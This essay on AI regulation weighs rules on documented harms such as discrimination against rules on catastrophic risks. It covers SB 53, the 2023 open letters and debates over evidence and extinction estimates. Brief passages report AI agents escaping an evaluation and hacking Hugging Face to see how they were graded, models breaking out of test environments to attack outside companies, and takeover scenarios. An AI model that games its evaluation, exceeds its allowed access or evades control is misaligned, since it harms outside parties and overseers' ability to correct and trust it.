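# Regulating Documented AI Harms Before Catastrophic Risks

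## What are the two kinds of AI rules, and how did they become rivals?

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies and public agencies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It has grown fast. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's primer for American legislators, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. News reports call all of these "AI legislation", though a law against biased hiring software and a law against AI-assisted bioweapons have little in common beyond the technology.

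Much of the debate over AI regulation has concerned two kinds of rules. Documented-harm rules mainly address discrimination, fraud, privacy breaches and similar injuries. Catastrophic-risk rules apply mainly to developers of the most capable models and are meant to prevent very large harm. A legislature can pass both, but many AI ethics scholars and some companies and investors came to see documented-harm rules as overdue and catastrophic-risk rules as premature. Others answered that lawmakers should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

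### Three terms

A documented harm is a recorded injury that AI has already caused to identifiable people. For example, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built its database by copying billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and similar laws elsewhere ended in a $50 million settlement.

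Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, and each statute sets its own threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of advanced models, is the most explicit. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal text as reproduced by the archive AGORA, covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that guides an amateur through releasing a pathogen would qualify, unless the information it gives is publicly available in similar form elsewhere. This exclusion leaves what specialists call marginal risk,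 the danger an AI system adds to what people could already do.

Existential risks are catastrophic risks that involve human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The standard example is a machine far more capable than people, with goals unlike theirs, that takes over the world. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another path, in which smaller social harms accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. On that view, the harms that AI ethicists study could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

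### Regulating a use, regulating a model

A rule about AI use applies to software that scores job applicants because the score helps decide who gets work. Colorado's 2024 AI law was of this type. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, those used where errors seriously affect people, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group. The law covered a system because of the decision it fed, regardless of the size of the underlying model.

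A rule about a model applies to the developer before anyone has decided what the model will be used for. SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and handling catastrophic risk, and summarise the results when they release a new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These are process rules, which require testing, disclosure and reporting but don't specify what a model may do.

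Rules use computing power as a threshold because officials can measure it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can observe. The EU chose 10^25 operations and President Biden's 2023 executive order chose 10^26, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies are a more stable target for regulation than models, because the frontier moves constantly and developers keep changing models after the first training run. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test.

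Regulators who oversee how AI is used can examine its effects, such as who got hired with a hiring tool, but they have to deal with many industries one at a time. Regulating developers can prevent a flaw from spreading to a thousand products, but a developer cannot easily tell a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack, since both ask about virology.

Whether to act before or after harm is a separate choice. Licensing and pre-release testing act before harm, while liability lets an injured person sue afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI favours prevention where harm is hard to reverse, though prevention requires regulators to predict the harm and may forbid too much. Liability lets courts learn from real cases, but the victim bears the loss first. It also works badly for very small and very large harms, because people with small losses rarely hire lawyers and no company could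 pay for a large enough disaster.

Supporters of both documented-harm rules and catastrophic-risk rules have wanted the law to act early. Documented-harm rules can work in advance as well as through lawsuits. Colorado's law, for example, called for risk management programmes and impact assessments without anyone first having to prove that a particular system had discriminated.

### Two research communities

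Most people who study these problems work in either AI safety or AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that might outmatch humanity. Researchers then turned this worry into engineering problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work is too complex to check. The field's direction was also shaped by effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a moral priority. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its researchers examined bias, accountability and secrecy in systems already in use. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for an old inequality that the software has copied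 and spread.

Besides their different training, the two camps disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay against the two-camp picture, calls this their main difference. Safety researchers generally expect AI capable of this to become possible, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Their views on urgency, funding and proportionate regulation follow from these estimates. The meaning of "safety" is also in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if the word covers only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

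Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI ethics or AI safety. However, they sorted papers by keyword, and by the same test 51% of authors with two or more papers had published in both fields, so the fields are less separate than the 83.1% suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how papers in each field discuss the other and found that the two groups mostly ignored each other. Of some 3,500 papers, 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. Only 32 tried to discredit it, and ethics papers did so about four times as often as safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort the papers and checked the rare cases by hand, so the small numbers are approximate.

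### The letters of 2023

The quarrel took place in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered more than 30,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

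In April the institute sent lawmakers a fuller list, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It proposed requiring a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of computing power, and holding developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. The brief opens with misinformation and discrimination as harms that AI systems were already causing. It also recommends that national agencies keep records of AI incidents, such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error.

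The March letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the hazards of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, criticised the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had made them first, but complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" drowned these out. They asked lawmakers for disclosure of training data and model designs, clear notice of synthetic media, accountability of builders for their products' output, and an end to exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four co-authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: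 "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Goudarzi, 2023), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no specific policy, such as a new agency, a threshold or a bill. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments to address the risk of extinction while also dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation.

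The center was more specific in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page note written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Its staff endorsed legal liability for AI harms and closer scrutiny of how developers build their models, both proposed by the AI Now Institute, as well as human oversight of automated decisions, which came from the EU draft. They recommended all three as remedies for both algorithmic bias and future dangers.

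The two camps' demands overlapped a good deal. Both wanted developers to answer for harm and to open their work to outsiders, and both the March letter and the reply to it called for labels on synthetic media. They differed on the pause and on controls on computing power, and only Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors raised labour conditions. The harder dispute was over whose account of the danger should guide lawmakers. Gebru and her co-authors saw in the March letter the influence of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, and did not want the priorities of a few privileged people to shape the law. Critics who already suspected that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms were not reassured when the chiefs of the leading laboratories signed the May statement. Because legislators have limited time, the two groups became rivals over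 what to regulate first.

### Evidence and size

"Documented" describes the evidence for a harm and "catastrophic" describes its size, so a harm can be both. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, separates a harm's size from whether it has happened. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call an event that led to actual harm an incident and one that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard, then grade both by severity.

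| | Harm | Serious harm | Harm that may exceed a society's capacity to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has happened | AI incident | Serious AI incident | AI disaster |
| Could plausibly happen | AI hazard | Serious AI hazard | Serious AI hazard |

Harm can occur without being documented. For example, a biased lending model can hurt many people without leaving a record if nobody audits it.

AI-enabled hacking fits several of these categories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on OECD incident records up to August 2026, rates the evidence for cyberattacks and fraud as strong and the actual harm as substantial. It finds limited real-world exposure to catastrophic and existential risks, with evidence mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Yet California's legislature lists AI-enabled hacking first among the catastrophic risks in the opening findings of SB 53,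 which give its reasons for acting. Hacking includes both documented harms, such as the theft of customer records, and what the law treats as catastrophes, such as an attack that a model runs without human oversight and that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Cases of self-harm involving chatbots show how much depends on how a statute counts incidents. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* reports that he had formed an intense emotional bond with one of the company's chatbots, and that her suit alleged negligence and a defective product. His death is documented, but the chatbot's role is harder to establish because many things affect a person's mental health. Even if chatbots contributed to a hundred such deaths in separate incidents, SB 53 would not treat the risk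 as catastrophic, because it requires a single incident. Perset and Aranda, by contrast, allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one.

Election deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of candidates, are easy to document, but their harm is hard to measure. Donald Trump's 2024 campaign circulated AI-generated images of Kamala Harris at a communist rally, and hardly anyone can say how many votes they changed. If a deepfake did swing a national election, the harm would be vast and hard to undo. More than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI campaign media, but federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's on free speech grounds.

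The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the evidence varies considerably from one risk to the next, which makes it a poor basis for ranking whole categories without examining the individual risks in each. The first question this raises concerns the standard of evidence, meaning how much proof, and what kind, people need before they think a rule is justified. Did those who put documented harms first hold a discrimination law to as high a standard as a law on frontier models? The second question is how ranking documented harms first affected legislation. By 2026, Colorado had repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the EU had postponed its high-risk rules, while rules aimed at catastrophe were coming into force.

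## Who says documented harms should be regulated first, and why?

Two groups rank documented harms first, for different reasons. AI ethics scholars and rights organisations want binding rules to protect the people AI systems are hurting now. A looser group of investors, companies and academics wants proof of harm before any heavy new rule, and considers the evidence weakest for the largest feared harms. The two groups make similar arguments about extinction risk but differ much more when legislatures consider discrimination bills.

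### The ethics-first case

When Gebru and her co-authors answered the pause letter in 2023, they attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. A law needs a victim, a cause and someone to hold responsible. If police arrest a man after a false face match, he can name the police force and the software vendor, and a legislature can tell both what to do differently, but nobody can do that for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

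Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues add an argument about scarcity in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, their response in the magazine *Noema* to the extinction statement of May 2023. Three of them are academics in Montreal and the fourth is a Google vice president. They point out that governments "only pass a certain number of laws each year" and that researchers and funders have limits too. They fear the public will neglect problems such as biased decisions, privacy and the effect of AI on workers, which they call "existing risks, not hypothetical ones".

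They also argue that putting existential risk first may weaken the response to known harms, but that putting known harms first does not weaken the response to existential risk. Manipulation is their best example. Organisations already train people to spot phishing emails, and governments could fund similar training and software against AI-written scams. The same defences would help against a superintelligence that tried to talk people into building it a power plant, whereas guessing at a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete rule. The argument is weaker for other harms. Auditing hiring software, for example, does nothing to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen.

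Richards and colleagues think the larger danger can safely wait because they expect plenty of warning. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. A machine could do without humanity only after people had automated mining, shipping, chip-making and the construction of power plants, and governments could step in at each of these "natural checkpoints". Governments could also refuse to give software control of weapons of mass destruction. The case for regulating documented harms first depends largely on this expectation of warning, which fits a takeover by machines better than misuse by people, who could release a virus without an automated economy.

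Richards and colleagues compare the demand to make extinction a global priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper for the rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp add that the probabilities in these calculations come from polling experts, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials.

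They also reject weighing total benefits against total harms. On a rights-based view, benefits elsewhere cannot cancel the violation of someone's basic rights, so a worker whom an algorithm unfairly rejects has a claim that no number of future lives can outweigh. This argument holds however likely a catastrophe is. The Pascal objection is narrower because it applies only to arguments with infinite or nearly infinite stakes. The thresholds in SB 53 are far lower, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle harms of that size.

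Some critics also argue that focusing on catastrophic risks benefits AI companies. Müller and Spielkamp write that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". If advanced AI stays under control, they reason, profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. On this view, a company can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for current harms. Lennard made a similar charge in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (September 2026), writing that people who argue over apocalypse and redemption overlook data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich.

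Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name is a form of marketing. She writes that John McCarthy coined the term for a 1955 grant proposal because he and his colleagues needed one name to cover the diverse problems they hoped to work on. She argues that the label still groups protein-structure software, chess programs and face matching together, as if one technology did all three.

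A warning isn't false just because a company benefits from it, though, and people on both sides of the debate have commercial interests. One of the four *Noema* authors works for Google, and a prominent advocate of waiting for proof invests in technology companies for a living.

### The evidence-first case

The venture capitalist Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, notes in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024) that every computer system, including AI, is already subject to decades of policy. He would go beyond that policy only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".

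Marginal risk is the risk with a technology minus the risk without it. Suppose a search engine gives an amateur a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a working poison, and a chatbot raises it to 3 in 10,000. The chatbot's marginal risk is the extra 2 in 10,000. Casado uses a narrower definition that counts only "a new class of risk" that forces a basic change in policy, as internet worms once did. The difference matters for law because if AI made ordinary fraud ten times as common, the marginal risk would be large under the first definition, but Casado could still call fraud an old class of risk and leave it to existing rules.

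He cited past warnings about AI that he considered false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. He concluded that AI appeared "tremendously safe".

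Repeated false alarms are a fair reason to discount the next one, but they are evidence only about the models that existed at the time. Less than two years later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) described hundreds of OpenAI agents that had reached the internet during an evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

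Casado said that leading academics had already proposed his approach. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) had recommended a marginal-risk framework in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* three months earlier, during the fight over SB 1047. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critique of such demands for proof, quotes the two side by side. But the seventeen academics asked for something milder than Casado did. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", a term they don't define, the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". On a natural reading, the term covers rules that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a licensing system, but not a duty to publish test results.

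In the meantime, they backed transparency requirements for advanced models and suggested a registry of capable ones, though they saw "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in American and European policy. They thought much riskier models were likely in the near future and wanted an early-warning system, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how to respond to possible findings. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice make a pathogen could still agree on what should happen if a test shows that one does.

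Bommasani and several of the same colleagues returned to the subject in a twenty-author paper in *Science* in July 2025. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that they wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that governments could "avoid being paralyzed" by the lack of it. He acknowledged that people had previously used demands for evidence to block regulation. The paper's proposals include independent testing before release, more openness from companies about how they reduce risk, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

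He also noted that fields differ in what they accept as proof. Health policy may rely on randomised trials and economic policy on forecasts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani helped to write, counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. By that standard, there can be evidence of a risk before anyone is harmed.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

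In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticise the probability estimates that are often used in place of evidence. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction through AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as one, but neither shows whether people can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it.

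Another way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, because the size and frequency of impacts follow a physical relationship. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements diverge wildly. Narayanan and Kapoor use a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a record of accurate prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

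| | Low (25th percentile) | Median | High (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why one can't simply trust whichever forecaster has the better record. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Their forecasts differ only on the least likely 1% of events, and by at most one percentage point.

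Let ε be her floor of 0.01. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and under it the average gap in their scores is on the order of ε². The Brier rule squares the forecaster's error, and under it the gap is on the order of ε³. Chance variation hides gaps that small. To tell the two apart reliably, a judge would need about 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can therefore keep an excellent record.

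Narayanan and Kapoor connect this to political legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probability estimates. This is a strong argument against anyone who presents a 10% chance of catastrophe as a measurement. But it doesn't support a low estimate either, and it doesn't apply to other kinds of evidence, such as a test in which a model breaks into a computer.

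### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and adoption by users and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that policy should concentrate on deployment because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

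The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that its argument about slow adoption doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse it recommends resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and security experts could test the defences of hospitals and power grids. Such measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

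They contrast resilience with "extraordinary" intervention, in which the government restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, puts the burden on companies other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They doubt that limits on access to powerful models would last, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

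### Where the two cases part

Casado's marginal-risk test and the ethics-first view differ most clearly on hiring discrimination. Suppose a company replaces biased recruiters with software that is exactly as biased. Applicants fare no worse than before, so the marginal risk is zero, and someone applying Casado's test would leave the matter to existing civil rights law. An ethics-first scholar would answer that each rejected applicant has been wronged, and that software can hide the wrong and repeat it across many employers. When Casado complained that "hundreds of AI-focused bills" were moving through statehouses, he made no exception for bills about bias.

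The academics fall somewhere in between. Bommasani and colleagues listed discrimination first among the risks to study, and asked for the marginal-risk framework to be applied to it as well as to bioweapons. An expensive new discrimination law would therefore have to meet the same high standard of evidence. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, reads Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* as an argument only against aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047, not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes or labour displacement.

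By November 2026 this middle position had a name and an organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research non-profit, STABL, and placed it on a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and institutional obstacles in its way. Many AI chief executives score high on power and low on obstacles. The three write that some of the industry's strongest critics, who put their hopes in slowing AI down, do too. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to limit the adoption of AI score low on power and high on obstacles. STABL's founders take both seriously and think too few others do.

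Their examples of harmful resistance include opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Many rights groups would defend limits on automated decisions as protection for the people affected. The "missing quadrant" fits poorly with a simple ranking of documented harms above catastrophe, because its proponents criticise some defenders of each kind of rule.

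### Who has changed position since 2023?

The evidence-first academics have changed their views the most. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they were shifting their focus from AI's present-day effects, the subject of their "AI Snake Oil" project, to its medium-term future. They then thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and gave the subject little space. In November 2026 they and Bommasani wrote that they take it seriously and want early warning of it. They still disagree with those who expect an explosion of progress. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and Narayanan's September 2026 essay on loss of control, at more than 13,000 words, is their most substantial writing on AI safety since *AI as Normal Technology*, but their main remedy is still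 resilience.

Bommasani's emphasis also shifted. In 2024 it was on the standard that evidence must meet, and in 2025 it was on the duty to produce that evidence. Deborah Raji, an ethics researcher known for audits of facial recognition, also contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, so at least one prominent scholar of documented harms has worked on rules for frontier models.

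The ethics-first writers have moved less. In a January 2026 article, Bender questions whether "artificial intelligence" names anything coherent, and Lennard repeated the distraction argument after the Hugging Face break-in. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously and want guardrails for an uncertain future, as long as numbers don't crowd out rights.

### Does "premature" follow from "unproven"?

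Weak evidence of a catastrophic risk doesn't by itself make a rule against it premature. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, r the share of that harm a rule would prevent, and c the cost of the rule. On the simplest test, the rule is worth having when p × r × H is greater than c. Weak evidence leaves p uncertain, not necessarily small. To call the rule premature, one must also show that it costs a lot, that it would achieve little, or that waiting would do little harm.

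The answer therefore depends on the proposed rule. The median estimates in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight. A halt to AI development might pass the test at one figure and fail at the other, while a duty to report dangerous incidents is such a small burden that it could pass at both. Narayanan and Kapoor argue along similar lines when they recommend policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader replied under their essay that the risk could also be high, and that policies should turn out well in that case too. The same reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

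The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper rejects the idea that some risks can be classed as "speculative" and then given low priority. Whether a risk is speculative depends on what evidence people have gathered so far, and they gather little about dangers they have decided to leave for later.

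The best reply from the evidence-first side concerns c, the cost, and how long it lasts. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the American government's attempt to control encryption software through export controls, a proposal to guarantee access for the authorities, and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They argue that a licensing system for AI models could do similar damage, and that governments would have to keep tightening it as models became cheaper to train. They also think r, the benefit, is small for such a rule, because a ban on releases relies on a single chokepoint and leaves society exposed once someone gets around it. On this view, it is better to strengthen defences now, gather evidence and settle in advance what finding would justify doing more.

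This is a much stronger reply to the case for a ban or a licence than to the case for disclosure, testing and incident reports, which most of these academics support anyway. It also assumes that governments will use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that federal action on resilience has been underwhelming. They also admit that there has been no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers, which their opponents also support. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events will force them into the extraordinary measures that Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid.

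## Why do others say catastrophic-risk rules cannot wait?

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen society's defences and gather evidence before they restrict powerful models. Many prominent computer scientists doubt there is enough time for this, and they want binding rules on frontier models before anyone has proved that one can cause a catastrophe. Other writers refuse to rank rules on documented harms against rules on catastrophic risks, because they think the same laws can address both. Some investors and officials see little need for new rules of either kind.

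### Acting before proof

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for acting early. The paper has 25 authors and appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

They worry most about harms that nobody can undo. Regulators usually learn from accidents. For example, investigators work out why a plane crashed, and the next plane is safer. That method fails if the first accident is a pandemic, or an AI system that has copied itself across servers around the world and resists removal.

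The argument also rests on speed. Bengio and colleagues reported that spending on training the most advanced models was tripling each year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates give roughly a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. At that pace, if a bill took two years to pass, the leading models would be trained with about a hundred times as much effective computing power as those that existed when it was written. Legislators would therefore be writing rules for systems they hadn't seen, though those systems wouldn't necessarily be a hundred times as dangerous, because capability doesn't rise in proportion to computing power.

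Bengio and colleagues conclude that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", but give no calculation to support this. The claim is plausible for low-cost preparation, such as hiring technical staff for a regulator, but less so for a halt to development.

Bengio and colleagues would limit costs by making the expensive rules conditional. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when models reached specified capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Legislators who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive could still vote for such a law. This is close to the blueprint that Bommasani and his co-authors proposed in 2024, but the two groups disagree about what should happen when a test finds no dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can show that a model has such an ability but can't reliably show that it lacks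 one, since a slightly different setup may bring the ability out. They therefore want developers to carry the burden of proof through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system stays within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. An inconclusive test would then count against release, whereas a regulator who needed strong evidence before imposing costly rules would have no grounds to act on it.

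However, the triggers depend on the same imperfect tests, so a model could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues recommend large safety margins, which would also hold back some harmless models.

David Krueger, one of the 25, also co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which compares demands for conclusive proof about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry's around 1985. The paper proposes starting with rules that make companies and governments produce evidence.

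The *Science* paper had asked only that governments be ready to license or halt development, but in October 2025 Bengio and Hinton both signed a statement, reported by CyberScoop, that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three dangers: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. In *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, published in TIME in December 2025, he argues for building safety into models from the beginning instead of patching them once dangerous abilities appear.

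Bengio also began to rely less on predictions. In an early 2026 interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In October 2026 he, Hinton and their *Science* co-author Gillian Hadfield signed an open letter with about 400 scientists on AI models that had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies. According to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), the signatories recommend disconnecting models capable of hacking from the internet in the short term, and warn that future incidents will be "far more damaging".

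Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reports that Hinton considers the risk of losing control of AI significant but thinks experts are guessing at the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard the estimates as guesses, but they conclude that governments lack grounds to restrict people's freedom, while Hinton concludes that developers should slow down. In a 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", over 1,250 AI researchers, many of them at the leading companies, asked for the means to slow AI development without committing to a slowdown. Information Age quotes their warning that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so.

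### Is the choice a false one?

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped draft the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article, Brauner and Chan (2023) answer the complaint that the statement distracted people from present harms. They argue that present and catastrophic harms have the same root causes.

One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan's example is an algorithm meant to give health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending to measure need, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. Researchers who worry about extinction fear that a far more capable system would make the same error, pursuing the measure its designers specified instead of the goal they intended. The other cause is competition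 with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty.

The two problems are similar, but the same remedy won't necessarily work for both. A hospital that uses spending to measure illness can switch to a better measure, but nobody knows the equivalent fix for a system that outthinks its supervisors. Brauner and Chan admit that work on the two problems sometimes differs, and the remedies they propose are broad: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social impact.

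Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), three law professors, argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that serious harms of both kinds require oversight when developers design, train, deploy and later modify a model. For example, the designers of a hiring model decide what it should predict, and training it on old hiring records can lead it to mark women down, as happened with Amazon's. The designers of a general-purpose model that can provide detailed information about viruses decide which dangerous material to leave out of its training data. A regulator could test both models before release, but a customer who later retrains either one may undo whatever made it pass. Inspecting either model at only one stage could therefore miss the fault.

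Tokson and colleagues' best example of a shared tool is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Testers can use the same exercise to find toxic output, learn how easily people can manipulate the model, and measure how much dangerous information it contains. Tokson and colleagues also argue that a law against present harms gives legislators something to amend when new dangers appear, and that people who care little about discrimination may vote for regulation because they fear catastrophe.

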